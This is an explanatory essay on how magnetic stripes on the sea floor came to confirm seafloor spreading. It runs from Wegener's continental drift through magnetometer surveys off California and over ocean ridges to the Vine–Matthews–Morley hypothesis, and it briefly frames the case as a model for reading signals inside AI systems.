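# Magnetic stripes on the sea floor as evidence for seafloor spreading, and whether any signal inside an AI system can be read as clearly

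## What was the dispute over continental drift, and how can rock record a magnetic field?

In seafloor spreading, new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. It is part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move a few centimetres a year and carry the continents with them. Most geologists resisted the idea of moving continents for half a century, then accepted it within a few years in the second half of the 1960s, in large part because of magnetic measurements at sea. Ships towing magnetometers, which measure magnetic field strength, had found long bands of slightly stronger and slightly weaker field over the ocean floor. In 1966 the bands turned out to match a sequence of reversals of the Earth's field that geologists had worked out from lavas on land. Few indirect signals have let scientists read a hidden history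 so clearly, which makes the case a useful standard for researchers trying to work out what an AI system is doing from the numbers inside it.

### Wegener's claim and its reception

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed continental drift in lectures and papers in 1912 and in a book in 1915. He argued that today's continents are pieces of a single supercontinent, Pangaea, that broke apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* sets out his evidence. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and both continents have the same sequence of sediments, which also appears in India, Australia and Antarctica. Fossil plants and animals on the two sides of the South Atlantic are very similar in old rocks but much less similar after the Cretaceous period. Roughly 300 million years ago, ice sheets left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil,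 India and Australia, while rocks of the same age in the northern hemisphere point to a tropical climate. If the continents had been where they are now, that ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere.

Geologists had explained the fossils by proposing land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener thought this physically impossible. Continents are made of lighter rock that floats on denser material (the principle of isostasy), so a strip of continent cannot sink to the depth of an ocean floor. If the lands had once touched and the connection could not have sunk, the lands must have moved apart.

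People who accepted such movement were called mobilists. Fixists held that the continents had kept their relative positions. In the United States, they were supported by a well-developed theory that continents and ocean basins were permanent features that formed as the early Earth cooled.

The weak point of Wegener's theory was its explanation of how the continents move. He proposed that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed them through the ocean floor, but critics soon showed that these forces were far too small. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys also raised a simpler objection, recounted in Le Pichon (2013), *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences*. The ocean floor, which Wegener treated as soft, is close to 0 °C and supports relief as large as that of the continents, so it must be about as strong as they are.

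Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, traces American opposition to drift to commitments that American geologists already had. She rejects the common explanation that drift failed because it lacked a mechanism. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had supplied one, in which heat from radioactivity would drive slow convection in the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, and the currents would drag the continents along. Geologists read and cited Holmes widely, but American opposition did not soften. American geologists prized a method that weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to them to have picked his answer first. Their very precise gravity predictions rested on a version of isostasy that drift appeared to contradict. They also inferred ancient climates from the way animals and climates go together today, and drift threatened that practice because a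 tropical latitude on a rearranged globe need not have had tropical animals.

In 1933 the Americans Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that isthmuses like Panama's had risen between the continents and later subsided. The only evidence for these isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain, but most American geologists were satisfied with the explanation. *Continental Drift* (O'Hara, 2018) reports that by 1944 Willis was calling drift "a fairytale".

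In *The role of latitude in mobilism debates*, Edward Irving gives the missing mechanism more weight than Oreskes does. He was a student in Britain around 1950 and remembers critics relentlessly citing the lack of a mechanism. The two accounts are compatible, since people can repeat an objection for years even if it isn't why they object. Holmes's failure to win Americans over is decent but not conclusive evidence for Oreskes's account. Three decades later, the Princeton geologist Harry Hess still described mantle convection in *History of Ocean Basins* (1962) as a radical hypothesis without wide acceptance, so a fixist could fairly have argued that drift still lacked a convincing mechanism.

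### How lava keeps a magnetic direction

New evidence came from the faint magnetism of ordinary rocks. Basalt, the most common lava, contains grains of magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide. These grains have magnetism of their own only below a threshold called the Curie temperature, about 580 °C for pure magnetite. Cox and Doell (1960), in *Review of Paleomagnetism*, explain that a small grain's magnetization can lie along only a few preferred directions, which depend on the grain's shape and crystal structure and are separated by energy barriers. While the rock is still hot, thermal energy flips the magnetization back and forth over these barriers, and it spends slightly more time pointing along the Earth's field. As the rock cools further, the flipping stops, leaving a slight surplus of magnetization along the field. Most of the magnetized regions in the rock point at random, but this small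 surplus can last for hundreds of millions of years.

Remanent magnetization is the magnetism that a rock keeps from the field in which it cooled. It differs from induced magnetization, which a rock has only while an outside field acts on it, as a nail does near a magnet. In an early check on the method, the French physicist Raymond Chevallier showed in 1925 that several lava flows on Mount Etna were magnetized parallel to the field that nearby observatories had measured when the flows erupted.

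Some old lavas are magnetized in the opposite direction to the Earth's present field. Geologists call the field's present polarity normal and the opposite polarity reversed; in a reversed period, a compass needle would have pointed south. The most obvious explanation for these lavas was that the field itself had reversed, but their minerals could also have been responsible. In 1951 Japanese researchers had found a lava, the Haruna dacite, that reliably acquired a magnetization opposed to the field applied to it. Jan Hospers in Iceland and Alexandre Roche in France had evidence against this as a general explanation. Among otherwise indistinguishable lavas, polarity depended on where a flow lay in the pile, as it would if the field had reversed between eruptions. Cox and Doell thought these data pointed strongly to real reversals, although research was continuing and nobody yet had a dated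 list of them.

### The magnetic evidence for drift in the 1950s

The direction frozen into a lava also gives the latitude at which it cooled. Averaged over thousands of years, the Earth's field is close to that of a bar magnet at the centre, lined up with the axis of rotation. Such a field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and in between its tilt from the horizontal, the inclination *I*, depends on the latitude λ:

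tan *I* = 2 tan λ

In late 1951 Irving planned a test on India, which Wegener and the climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought had moved far north. The Indian Geological Survey sent him samples, marked with their orientation, from the Deccan Traps, lavas about 65 million years old that lie near 19° north. A lava cooling there now would acquire a magnetization that dips about 35° below the horizontal. The average direction in Irving's samples was 31° west of north and 56° *above* the horizontal, as expected for a field of normal polarity south of the equator. Half the tangent of 56° is 0.74, which corresponds to a latitude of about 36° south, give or take 10°. India had apparently moved north by some 55° of latitude, or 6,000 km. Köppen and Wegener had estimated 49° from climate-sensitive deposits such as glacial debris, along with an anticlockwise turn of about 30°, which agreed with the westward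 direction of the samples.

Magnetic directions from one continent can't show by themselves that it drifted, because the pole may have moved instead. To distinguish the two, the Cambridge researchers converted the directions from rocks of many ages into a series of pole positions, called an apparent polar wander path, and compared the paths from different continents. If the continents had never moved relative to one another, the paths should all have been the same, but they differed. North America's path lay to the west of Europe's, as if the Atlantic had once been closed, and Australia's approached the present pole from an opposite longitude. Keith Runcorn, who led the group, had at first tried to explain the results by movement of the pole alone, but he changed his mind because of the American rocks.

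Irving also checked the magnetic latitudes against geological evidence of past climate. Magnetism in northern European rocks indicated low latitudes in the Permian period, about 300 to 250 million years ago, which agreed with the region's desert sandstones and salt deposits. If the continents had been fixed, the European latitudes would have placed India and Australia near the equator too, but glaciers had left debris in both countries at the time. Measurements of Australian rocks instead gave a latitude of about 70° south, consistent with the glacial debris there.

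This persuaded the British groups who made the measurements and some of their colleagues, but it had much less effect elsewhere. According to Irving, support for mobilism was rare until the late 1950s and uncommon until the mid-1960s. Not everyone at Cambridge was receptive either. Irving told EARTH Magazine's *Down to Earth With* that his thesis there failed and that he caught the first boat to a job in Australia.

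American specialists had a technical reason for holding back. The polar paths rest on the assumption that the ancient field, too, averaged out to a bar magnet along the Earth's axis. Allan Cox and Richard Doell, of the US Geological Survey, compiled every measurement available to them and found the assumption sound for roughly the last 30 million years. For older rocks, from the Mesozoic era and the early Tertiary period, they judged a relatively fast-changing field to be a more plausible explanation than large-scale drift. The objection was serious, but Irving's comparison with climate counts against it, because a fast-changing field would not have given latitudes that matched the evidence of ancient glaciers and deserts.

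Most geologists could not judge such an argument because they did not know the methods and the specialists disagreed, so many waited. The marine geologist Robert Dietz (1961), in *Continent and Ocean Basin Evolution by Spreading of the Sea Floor*, thought that scepticism about drift was vanishing rapidly. But Le Pichon, then a young scientist at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York who believed the continents were fixed, remembers that most of the senior geophysicists at the American Geophysical Union's meetings immediately attacked the few supporters of drift who dared to speak.

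### A floor that moves

Meanwhile oceanographers were mapping the sea bed with money from the US Navy, which was interested in submarine warfare. The largest feature they found was the system of mid-ocean ridges. These are broad swells in the ocean floor, on average about 1,300 km wide and 2.5 km high by Hess's figures. The Mid-Atlantic Ridge, for example, runs down the middle of the Atlantic. Many ridges have a rift valley along the crest, with shallow earthquakes beneath it and unusually high heat flow. In 1956 Maurice Ewing and Bruce Heezen of Lamont predicted that the rift ran continuously through the oceans, and estimates put its length at about 60,000 km.

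Hess combined these observations into one hypothesis, which he circulated in 1960 and published in 1962. He proposed that mantle rock rises beneath the ridges, reaches the surface at the crest and moves away on each side at about 1 cm a year. Where the mantle sinks again, mainly around the Pacific, it takes the old sea floor down with it. The moving mantle carries the continents, so they don't have to plough through it, which answered Jeffreys's objection. Hess assumed the rate of spreading. He accepted that Africa and South America had separated, and if they moved apart at 2 cm a year, they would have been in contact about 200 million years ago, near the time when the geological record suggested they split.

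Hess's best evidence was the thinness of the sediment on the ocean floor. If sediment settles at 1 cm per thousand years, a floor 4 billion years old should carry 40 km of it, or about 17 km after compaction. Seismic soundings found about 1.3 km, which at the same rate takes only some 260 million years to build up. Undersea volcanoes were also too few for an ancient floor, and nobody had recovered anything older than the late Cretaceous from the deep sea. Hess nonetheless called his paper "an essay in geopoetry". He wrongly took the oceanic crust to be serpentine, which is mantle rock altered by water. It is mainly basalt, which records magnetic fields well. Dietz published a similar scheme in 1961, before Hess's paper was in print, and named it sea-floor spreading.

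None of this evidence forced fixists to accept continental drift. Several writers supposed that sediment had settled more slowly in the past. Ewing accepted that there were convection currents under the rift but believed that they stopped short of the surface, so they stretched the sea floor without replacing it. Heezen thought that the whole Earth was expanding and the oceans with it, which would also make the floor young. Hess rejected this because nobody knew what could cause such expansion, and because keeping the oceans full would take a vast amount of extra water.

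### What a magnetometer measures at sea

A magnetometer towed behind a ship records the total magnetic field at each point. Most of this field comes from the Earth's core and varies smoothly over long distances. Geophysicists subtract this expected background, and the remainder is the magnetic anomaly, which comes mostly from magnetized rock below the ship. They used to give it in gammas (1 gamma is 1 nanotesla). If the background is 50,000 gammas, a reading of 50,300 means an anomaly of +300 and a reading of 49,700 means an anomaly of −300. Either anomaly is 0.6 per cent of the background.

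A high reading on a magnetic anomaly map may come from more magnetite, rock nearer the surface, or a remanent magnetization that adds to the present field. Cox and Doell noted in 1960 that people interpreting these maps usually assumed the magnetization was induced, and therefore parallel to today's field. They advised testing this assumption on samples, because remanent magnetization often points in a different direction and may be stronger than induced magnetization. Anyone who assumed induced magnetization would see only differences between rocks in such a map, and no record of the past field.

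If Hess and Dietz were right, the sea floor should be new at the crest of a ridge and grow steadily older with distance on both sides, whereas a permanent floor should show no such order. Heezen's expanding Earth would also make new floor at the ridges, so this test could distinguish a moving floor from a fixed one but could not decide between Hess and Heezen. Dredges and coring tubes brought up rock and mud from scattered points, far too few to trace ages across an ocean. In 1960 nobody knew what else a ship could measure while crossing a ridge to tell a spreading floor from a permanent one.

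## What did magnetometers at sea find before anyone could explain it?

Measurements of the magnetic field's strength eventually did this. Ships had been recording it on occasional crossings since 1948, using two kinds of magnetometer.

### The fluxgate and the proton magnetometer

The fluxgate magnetometer came out of the hunt for submarines. According to Morley (1986), Victor Vacquier and a colleague developed it at the Gulf oil company shortly before the Second World War, and Gulf turned it over to the US Navy. The sensing element is a rod of an alloy that magnetizes easily but only up to a limit, called saturation. An alternating current in a coil around the rod saturates it in one direction and then the other, many times a second. With no outside field, the two halves of each cycle mirror each other. A field along the rod makes it saturate slightly sooner in one direction, and this imbalance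 produces a voltage that grows with the field. A rod responds only to the part of the field along its length, so the instrument has three rods at right angles. Motors turn the mount until two of the rods detect no field. The third then lies along the field and measures its full strength.

The proton-precession magnetometer relies on the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, which behave like tiny spinning magnets. A coil around a bottle of water, or another liquid rich in hydrogen, produces a strong field that lines up a slight majority of the protons. When the current stops, the protons swing round the direction of the Earth's field, as a tilted top swings round the vertical, and induce a faint alternating voltage in the coil. The frequency *f* of this motion, in hertz, is proportional to the field *B* in gammas:

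*f* = 0.04258 *B*

In a field of 50,000 gammas, protons precess at 2,129 Hz, and a reading of 2,142 Hz means a field of about 50,300 gammas. The constant relating frequency to field is a property of the proton and is the same in every instrument, so the readings don't drift as a fluxgate's do. Fluxgate users had to check their readings against another reference, often a proton magnetometer.

### From a ship's track to an anomaly profile

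A steel ship is a large magnet. Its field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the length of the tow cable cuts the disturbance to about an eighth. The Canadian geophysicist Morley recalls in *The Zebra Pattern* (2001) that aircraft crews had the same problem and towed their fluxgate magnetometers on an 80-foot cable. Mason and Raff towed theirs in a streamlined housing 500 feet (about 150 m) behind the ship for the largest of the early surveys at sea, off the west coast of the United States (*Magnetic Survey off the West Coast of North America*, 1961). They estimated the standard deviation of a single reading at 15 gammas, including drift and the ship's remaining effect. The error between two points on the same line was negligible.

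They also had to know where the ship was. Navigators had traditionally fixed their position from the stars and used speed and heading to work out the course between fixes, a method Zachariades (1973) judges too inaccurate for detailed surveys. An error of a few miles matters little on a single ocean crossing, but it can badly distort a map made from lines a few miles apart. Off California, radio beacons on shore gave a position about every 8 miles with a probable error of about 0.1 mile. *Horizontal Displacements in the Floor of the Northeastern Pacific Ocean* (Vacquier, Raff and Warren, 1961) estimates that its survey positions farther out, beyond the reach of good radio fixes, were wrong by 1 to 2 miles on average.

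The field also changes with time. Electric currents in the upper atmosphere make it rise and fall by about 30 gammas over a day at these latitudes, and seldom by more than 50 except during magnetic storms. A survey can correct for this with records from a fixed station nearby. Mason and Raff did not correct for it, because their anomalies were about 400 gammas. This seems safe, since a ship at 10 knots crosses a band 20 km wide in about an hour, and the daily change is much too slow to be mistaken for one. A storm would not produce a peak at the same longitude on the next line, which the ship sailed a day or so later.

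Mason and Raff obtained the background by smoothing the map of observed values until only the broad trends remained. An anomaly profile is a plot of the anomaly against distance along the track.

### A peak over the ridge crest

Lamont towed a fluxgate magnetometer from Dakar to Barbados in 1948, but its attempts to repeat the crossing failed because cables and connectors broke. More crossings followed in the 1950s, and several showed a strong magnetic anomaly over the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. In 1957 Maurice Ewing, Julius Hirshman and Bruce Heezen suggested that the anomaly might run along the whole length of the ridge. By the mid-1960s, Heirtzler, Le Pichon and Baron had enough profiles from several oceans to describe its source in *Magnetic anomalies over the Reykjanes Ridge* (1966) as a strongly magnetized body about 10 km wide and 6–10 km thick, with its top at the sea floor.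 The anomaly was weak or missing near the fracture zones, where faults cut across the ridge.

The profiles showed no clear pattern on either side of this central anomaly. A peak on one crossing had no obvious match on the next, which might be hundreds of kilometres away. Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, reports that Vacquier concluded from this that no linear anomalies ran parallel to the central one. This was a reasonable conclusion from widely spaced profiles alone, but such profiles could not rule out bands that changed along the ridge or were interrupted by faults.

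### The *Pioneer* survey

The magnetic survey that revealed the bands was added to a naval mapping project. In the mid-1950s the US Navy hired the *Pioneer*, a ship of the Coast and Geodetic Survey, to chart the sea floor off the west coast in detail. Ronald Mason, a geophysicist from Imperial College London, was then at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and Scripps asked to tow a magnetometer behind the ship. John Lyman, an official at the Navy's Hydrographic Office, described what followed in a 1972 memo, which Korgen later published in *A Voice from the Past*. The Navy refused at first because putting out the cable would slow the ship. Lyman persuaded his superior to allow it on two conditions: the cable must take up almost no ship time, and the commander could cut it and abandon the instrument whenever he thought it endangered his mission. Lyman thought the magnetometer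 "would not have lasted 36 hours" on a naval vessel under such an order, but the Coast Survey's officers were more patient.

Secrecy was another obstacle, because the Navy classified detailed depth charts and the geophysical data that went with them. Mason published only the anomalies, which were not classified.

USGS's *Marine magnetic data from twelve cruises of Pioneer and Rehoboth* (2023) preserves readings from eleven *Pioneer* cruises in 1955 and 1956 and one by a Navy ship. The survey covered a strip 250 to 300 miles wide between latitudes 32° and 52° north. Its lines were normally 5 miles apart, about twice the depth of the water. That was close enough to follow a structure from one line to the next, since most details much narrower than the water's depth are blurred at the surface. Most lines ran east–west, which NOAA's *Early magnetic profiles from PIONEER surveys* describes as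 serendipitous. A ship sailing north or south could have stayed over a single band for days.

Mason and Raff's map shows long bands of high and low magnetic field running almost exactly north–south. The main bands keep a heading of 5° west of north for 500 nautical miles (about 900 km), from the southern edge of the map to the Mendocino fault, and are remarkably uniform in strength and width. *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges* (Vine and Matthews, 1963) gives their usual width as about 20 km, with steep gradients at the edges. Nobody had seen anything on this scale over a continent. The bands also crossed an undersea plain with hardly any relief, where Mason and Raff had no reason to expect them. A companion paper, *Magnetic survey off the west coast of North America* (Raff and Mason, 1961), covers the northern half of the area. *Scientific American*'s summary of its article on the work,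 *The Magnetism of the Ocean Floor* (Raff, 1961), called the picture puzzling.

The area contained short pieces of spreading ridge off Oregon, Washington and Vancouver Island, but few people recognized them as such. According to Vine, many researchers still believed in 1966 that the Pacific bands did not run parallel to any past or present ridge. In the Atlantic, oceanographers had found a ridge but no obvious bands.

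### Matching the bands across faults

Three large east–west faults cut the surveyed area, and the bands break off at each of them. Mason and Vacquier noticed that the sequence of bands north of the southernmost fault, the Murray, reappeared south of it, shifted sideways. A single peak could match almost any other, but a series of peaks of unequal width and spacing should line up at only one offset. Here, a section 200 km long lined up after a shift of 84 nautical miles, or about 155 km. The shift was right-lateral, meaning that to someone facing the fault, the far side has moved to the right.

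Within the area of the *Pioneer* map, no match was visible at the other two faults. Scripps sent the *Horizon* out in December 1958 to look for one at the Pioneer fault, and the *Spencer F. Baird* extended the survey westward in 1959 and 1960. Vacquier and colleagues slid the profiles north of the Pioneer fault eastward by about 3° of longitude, or 265 km, and found a good fit. At the Mendocino fault, they needed a further shift of 640 nautical miles, nearly 1,200 km. Both shifts were left-lateral. The match is not perfect everywhere, because some bands end where there is no major fault. The sparse western tracks could be contoured only by assuming that the bands there also ran north–south, but the profiles do not depend on that assumption.

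These offsets were far larger than most that geologists had proposed on land. Estimates for the San Andreas fault, for example, went up to about 640 km since the Jurassic. Vacquier and colleagues pointed out that the offsets were as large as the distances continents were supposed to have drifted. They also saw a problem for the usual version of drift, in which rigid continents push through a soft ocean floor. The floor had apparently slipped more than 1,000 km along a fault without distorting the bands on either side, so it had to be rigid too. They called this a paradox and expected its resolution to be an important advance.

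Vacquier and colleagues tried to date the bands and got it badly wrong. Nothing on the American continent showed a displacement of 1,400 km. They supposed that the faults had once continued into the continent and that movement on the San Andreas had since separated the two parts. On that assumption, the slipping must have stopped by some time in the Cretaceous. At 1 cm a year, the Mendocino slip would have taken another 100 million years before that. The bands had to be older still, so they assigned them to the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, or earlier. Later work showed that the floor there is much younger. They acknowledged that their argument rested on an unproved assumption about the faults, and that without it the bands could be of any age. By matching the bands precisely, they had learned how far the bands were displaced but almost nothing about how they formed.

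### What kind of rock could produce them?

Mason and Raff tried to explain the bands with a forward model, which calculates the measurements that an assumed structure would produce. They placed a flat slab of magnetic rock under each band of high field, calculated the anomaly at the surface, and adjusted the slab until the calculated curve matched the measured one. The close match proved little, because infinitely many arrangements of magnetic rock give the same anomaly.

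Distance blurs an anomaly, so one with sharp edges must have a source near the sea floor. There is also a limit to how magnetic rock can be, so a source that produces hundreds of gammas must have a minimum thickness, which Vacquier and colleagues estimated at 2 km. The oceanic crust has a main layer about 5 km thick, a thinner and then poorly understood "second layer" above it, and loose sediment on top. Slabs in the second layer fitted the data well, as did slabs through the whole crust. Slabs confined to the main layer generally gave curves that were too smooth.

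Mason and Raff were left with three geological candidates:

- bodies of strongly magnetic rock, such as basalt lava flows, within the second layer;
- folds or fault blocks that raised the main layer closer to the sea floor, like the ranges of Nevada;
- intrusions of strongly magnetic material from the mantle, extending through the whole crust.

They could adjust each of these to fit the same profile almost exactly. But all three should have left other traces. Raised blocks or intrusions 20 km wide should affect the shape of the sea floor, or at least the speed of seismic waves in the crust. Over most of the area, the bands bore little relation to the topography. Seismic waves travelled at about the same speed under the bands as between them, although Mason and Raff cautioned that they had too few measurements to be sure.

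Some of these objections did not apply to lava flows, because they could lie hidden in the second layer. But lava spreads into whatever low ground is available, and these flows would have had to fill one strip 20 km wide, leave the next one nearly empty, and keep to these straight edges for hundreds of kilometres. Vine and Matthews considered this the most plausible of Mason's models but still objected to the very severe restrictions it placed on where lava could flow.

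The relief of the sea floor could not explain the bands either. Vacquier and colleagues calculated that the Pioneer Ridge, which rises about 370 m, accounts for no more than a tenth of the largest anomalies in its fault zone. One crossing of the ridge showed no large anomaly.

The bands were hard to explain partly because of how geophysicists calculated magnetic effects. Morley recalls that the standard mathematical models included only induced magnetization, because nobody could know the direction of the remanent part without a rock sample. Mason and Raff similarly expressed the contrast between their slabs and the surrounding rock as a difference in susceptibility, the measure of how strongly a rock responds to an outside field. If all the magnetization is induced, a band of low field off California can only be a strip with less magnetic material in it, so every candidate explanation required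 strongly and weakly magnetic rock to alternate repeatedly. Cox and Doell had warned against this assumption in 1960, but testing it on the Pacific bands would have required oriented samples from under several kilometres of water.

### Two surveys over ridges

In November 1962 the British survey ship HMS *Owen* mapped an area of 50 by 40 nautical miles on the Carlsberg Ridge in the north-west Indian Ocean, where the mountainous sea floor is between about 1.6 and 4 km deep. A trough of negative anomalies followed the central valley, with positive anomalies over the mountains on both sides. The central anomaly is a trough here and a peak in the North Atlantic because of the difference in latitude. Near the magnetic equator the Earth's field is almost horizontal, and a body magnetized along it weakens the field directly above. The trough therefore indicates strongly magnetized rock of normal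 polarity under the valley, as the peak does in the Atlantic. Vine and Matthews, who analysed the survey at Cambridge, could not see why such rock should lie there and nowhere else under the ridge.

The survey also allowed a better test of whether topography could explain the anomalies, because the relief here was bare volcanic rock. Vine and Matthews calculated the anomalies that the sea floor would produce on three lines across the ridge if all of it were magnetized along the present field. The results looked little like the measurements. They then used a computer to find the direction of magnetization that best fitted each of two isolated volcanoes. One was magnetized roughly along today's field, although the fit was poor. The other gave a good fit with a magnetization close to the reverse of today's field. Two volcanoes are a small sample, and neighbouring rocks disturbed the measurements,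 but the second volcano was hard to reconcile with purely induced magnetization. It helped lead Vine and Matthews to explain the bands by seafloor spreading in a paper published in September 1963.

A much larger survey of a ridge followed within weeks. Lamont and the US Naval Oceanographic Office had been planning it since 1961, partly to find out whether linear anomalies were related to how ridges form. They chose the Reykjanes Ridge, the part of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge south-west of Iceland, because it had an unusually strong central anomaly, good radio navigation and a magnetic observatory nearby. In October and November 1963 an aircraft flew 58 parallel courses across the ridge, 5 to 10 km apart and at a height of 460 m, and 12 more along it. Heirtzler and colleagues describe the area as about 350 km square, while Vine describes it as roughly 400 km square. The positions were uncertain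 by up to 6 km, more than off California, but the anomalies were much stronger.

From about 12,000 of the readings, they fitted a simple formula for the background field *F* in gammas, where θ is the latitude north and φ the longitude west, in degrees:

*F* = 48,633 + 184.4 (θ − 50) + 121.9 (φ − 20)

At 60° north and 28° west, for instance, the background is about 51,450 gammas, so a reading of 53,000 there would mean an anomaly of about +1,550.

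The central anomaly was about 40 km wide and measured nearly 3,000 gammas from peak to trough. On each side of it, Heirtzler and colleagues could follow six smaller anomalies, each about 15 km wide and 500 to 1,000 gammas strong, along the entire length of the survey. They ran parallel to the ridge, and the two sides were symmetrical even in smaller details. Beyond about 100 km from the crest, the pattern became weaker and less regular. Vacquier had been wrong about the ridges, which did have bands, but finding them took closely spaced survey lines.

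Heirtzler and colleagues nonetheless doubted that the bands recorded reversals of Earth's magnetic field. A depth profile across the ridge suggested that its flanks consist of tilted blocks of rock about as wide as the anomalies. They argued that if later work confirmed this match, the ridge's tectonic history would be the main cause of the pattern. They had only four long depth profiles of the flanks, about 200 km apart, too few to show whether the blocks ran parallel to the ridge as the anomalies did.

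## Why would a spreading sea floor carry magnetic stripes?

Fred Vine began a doctorate at Cambridge in 1962, and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, gave him the Carlsberg Ridge survey to interpret. As an undergraduate, Vine had heard Hess lecture on seafloor spreading. According to his obituary in Geoscientist, *Frederick John Vine* (2025), he linked the survey's reversely magnetized volcano to Hess's hypothesis. Edward Bullard, a Cambridge geophysicist interested in the origin of the Earth's magnetic field, knew about its reversals and could reassure Vine that his modelling was correct.

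### The hypothesis of Vine and Matthews

Vine and Matthews published their explanation in *Nature* on 7 September 1963. It rests on three assumptions:

- the Earth's field has reversed many times;
- the magnetization of oceanic rock is mainly remanent;
- the sea floor spreads away from the ridges.

Hot rock rises under the crest of a ridge and forms new crust. As the crust cools below its Curie temperature, it becomes magnetized in the direction of Earth's magnetic field at that time. Newer rock then splits this crust down the middle, and the two halves move apart. While the field keeps the same polarity, the strip of crust magnetized in that direction grows wider on each side of the ridge. After the field reverses, new rock at the ridge axis becomes magnetized the opposite way, while the older rock keeps its original direction. After many reversals, the floor consists of long strips of alternating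 polarity. Vine later compared this moving floor to the tape in a tape recorder. If the rock had only the magnetization induced by the present field, a floor made of one kind of rock would have no stripes.

In 1963, Vine and Matthews called their theory "virtually a corollary" of current ideas about spreading and reversals, but specialists were still arguing about both. By 1966, according to Vine, reversals and the importance of remanence were more firmly established. He argued that a match between predicted and measured anomalies would therefore be close to a proof of spreading.

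The hypothesis also explained why strongly magnetized rock seemed to lie only under the central valley of a ridge. Vine and Matthews proposed that only the central block, the youngest, is magnetized in a single direction. Volcanoes and lava flows later added younger rock to the other blocks, often of opposite polarity, which cancels part of their magnetization. In the models of the Atlantic and Carlsberg ridges, they therefore made the central block twice as strongly magnetized as its neighbours. For the Carlsberg Ridge, they used about 2 amperes per metre (A/m) for the central block and 1 A/m for its neighbours. The two volcanoes had given a higher value, about 5 A/m, and Vine and Matthews suggested that this was because fine-grained lava is more magnetic than the coarser rock beneath it.

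They recalculated one of the lines across the Carlsberg Ridge with blocks about 20 km wide, alternately normal and reversed, and suggested that about half of the oceanic crust might be reversely magnetized. They did not try to match measured profiles in detail or derive the block width from the dates of reversals. Their curves showed only that reversals could produce anomalies of the right general form.

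Vine and Matthews also cited the trial drilling for Project Mohole, an American attempt to drill through the oceanic crust. The drill had gone 40 feet (12 m) into a lava flow that was reversely magnetized, although the anomalies nearby indicated a normally magnetized block. They interpreted this as younger lava lying on an older block. A critic could equally have counted it against them, since the only rock drilled there had the wrong polarity.

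### Morley's rejected letter

Lawrence Morley reached the same idea several months earlier. He ran the Geological Survey of Canada's airborne magnetic mapping and had seen many negative anomalies over the Canadian Shield that suggested reversely magnetized rock. One lay over Yamaska Mountain, near Montreal, where his colleague André Larochelle confirmed the reversed polarity from rock samples. When the map of the Pacific bands appeared in 1961, Morley was sure remanence was the cause, but he could not explain why the reversed rock lay in stripes. In Morley (1986), *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting*, he recalls finding the answer in December 1962, when he came across Dietz's paper on seafloor spreading.

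Morley's letter, which he printed in full in 2001, goes further than Vine and Matthews by estimating how fast the sea floor moved. A search of the literature had found 136 cases of normal polarity and 141 of reversed polarity since the Carboniferous period, so the field seemed to have spent about as long in each state. Work on Icelandic lavas suggested a reversal about every half million years. On the Pacific map, one positive and one negative band together measured about 35 km. If this distance represented two reversals, or a million years, the floor had moved at about 3.5 cm a year. Morley warned that the figure was good only to an order of magnitude, and proposed improving it by dating rocks from widely spaced places in the Pacific and counting the reversals between them.

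Morley also suggested a test. Some of the flat-topped undersea mountains called guyots produced magnetic anomalies, while others had little or no effect. He thought the apparently non-magnetic ones were reversely magnetized, so their remanent magnetization roughly cancelled their induced magnetization. If the guyots had formed at the ridge along with the floor around them, the apparently non-magnetic ones should always lie in the negative bands and the magnetic ones in the positive bands.

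Morley sent the letter to *Nature* in February 1963. The journal rejected it two months later, saying it had no room. He then submitted it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. In June he presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists at the Royal Society of Canada, and nobody asked a question. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* kept the letter until late August and sent it back with a referee's note. According to Morley's 2001 account, the referee called the idea "most appropriate over martinis".

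Others give different reasons for the rejections. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* states that both journals found the idea too speculative, and Linda Hall Library's *Drummond Matthews* (2026) that *Nature* rejected the paper for lack of data. Morley's account is first-hand, but he wrote it decades later, and in 1986 he had remembered the referee mentioning a cocktail party. His letter did lack new measurements, as he worked from published maps, whereas Vine and Matthews had a detailed survey of a ridge and a volcano that was apparently magnetized in reverse.

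Vine and Matthews published their paper about a week after Morley's letter was rejected a second time. Morley did not resubmit it because he feared being accused of plagiarism. He and Larochelle published the idea in 1964. In *Potential Theory in Gravity and Magnetic Applications* (1995), Blakely credits them with reaching it independently. Most writers now call it the Vine–Matthews–Morley hypothesis, though Linda Hall Library notes that Morley's name comes first in Canada.

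### What the hypothesis predicted

The bands should run parallel to the ridge, because all the rock along the axis cools in the same field and then moves away together. They should also be symmetrical about the ridge, because both sides receive new rock at the same time and so should have the same sequence of polarities going outward. If one side spreads faster, its bands will be wider, but their order will not change. Neither the 1963 paper nor Morley's letter mentions symmetry, although it follows directly from the mechanism. In 1966 Vine listed parallel bands and symmetry as the two most obvious consequences of the hypothesis.

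The third prediction concerns the widths of the bands. In February 1964 Backus wrote it as a formula in *Nature*. If the floor on one side moves away from the axis at a speed *v*, a period of one polarity lasting a time *T* produces a stripe of width

*w* = *vT*

A stripe 20 km wide that formed in half a million years implies a speed of 4 cm a year. The central stripe, however, extends to both sides of the axis, so it is 2*vT* wide, where *T* is the time since the last reversal. If that reversal was 700,000 years ago and each side moves at 2 cm a year, the central stripe is 28 km wide.

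This prediction is demanding because the field reverses everywhere at once, so every ridge should record the same sequence of stripes. If a ridge spreads at a constant speed, the widths of its stripes must be proportional to the lengths of the polarity periods. A ridge that spreads twice as fast should have stripes twice as wide. Once somebody had dated the reversals independently, the speed would be the only number left to adjust for each ridge.

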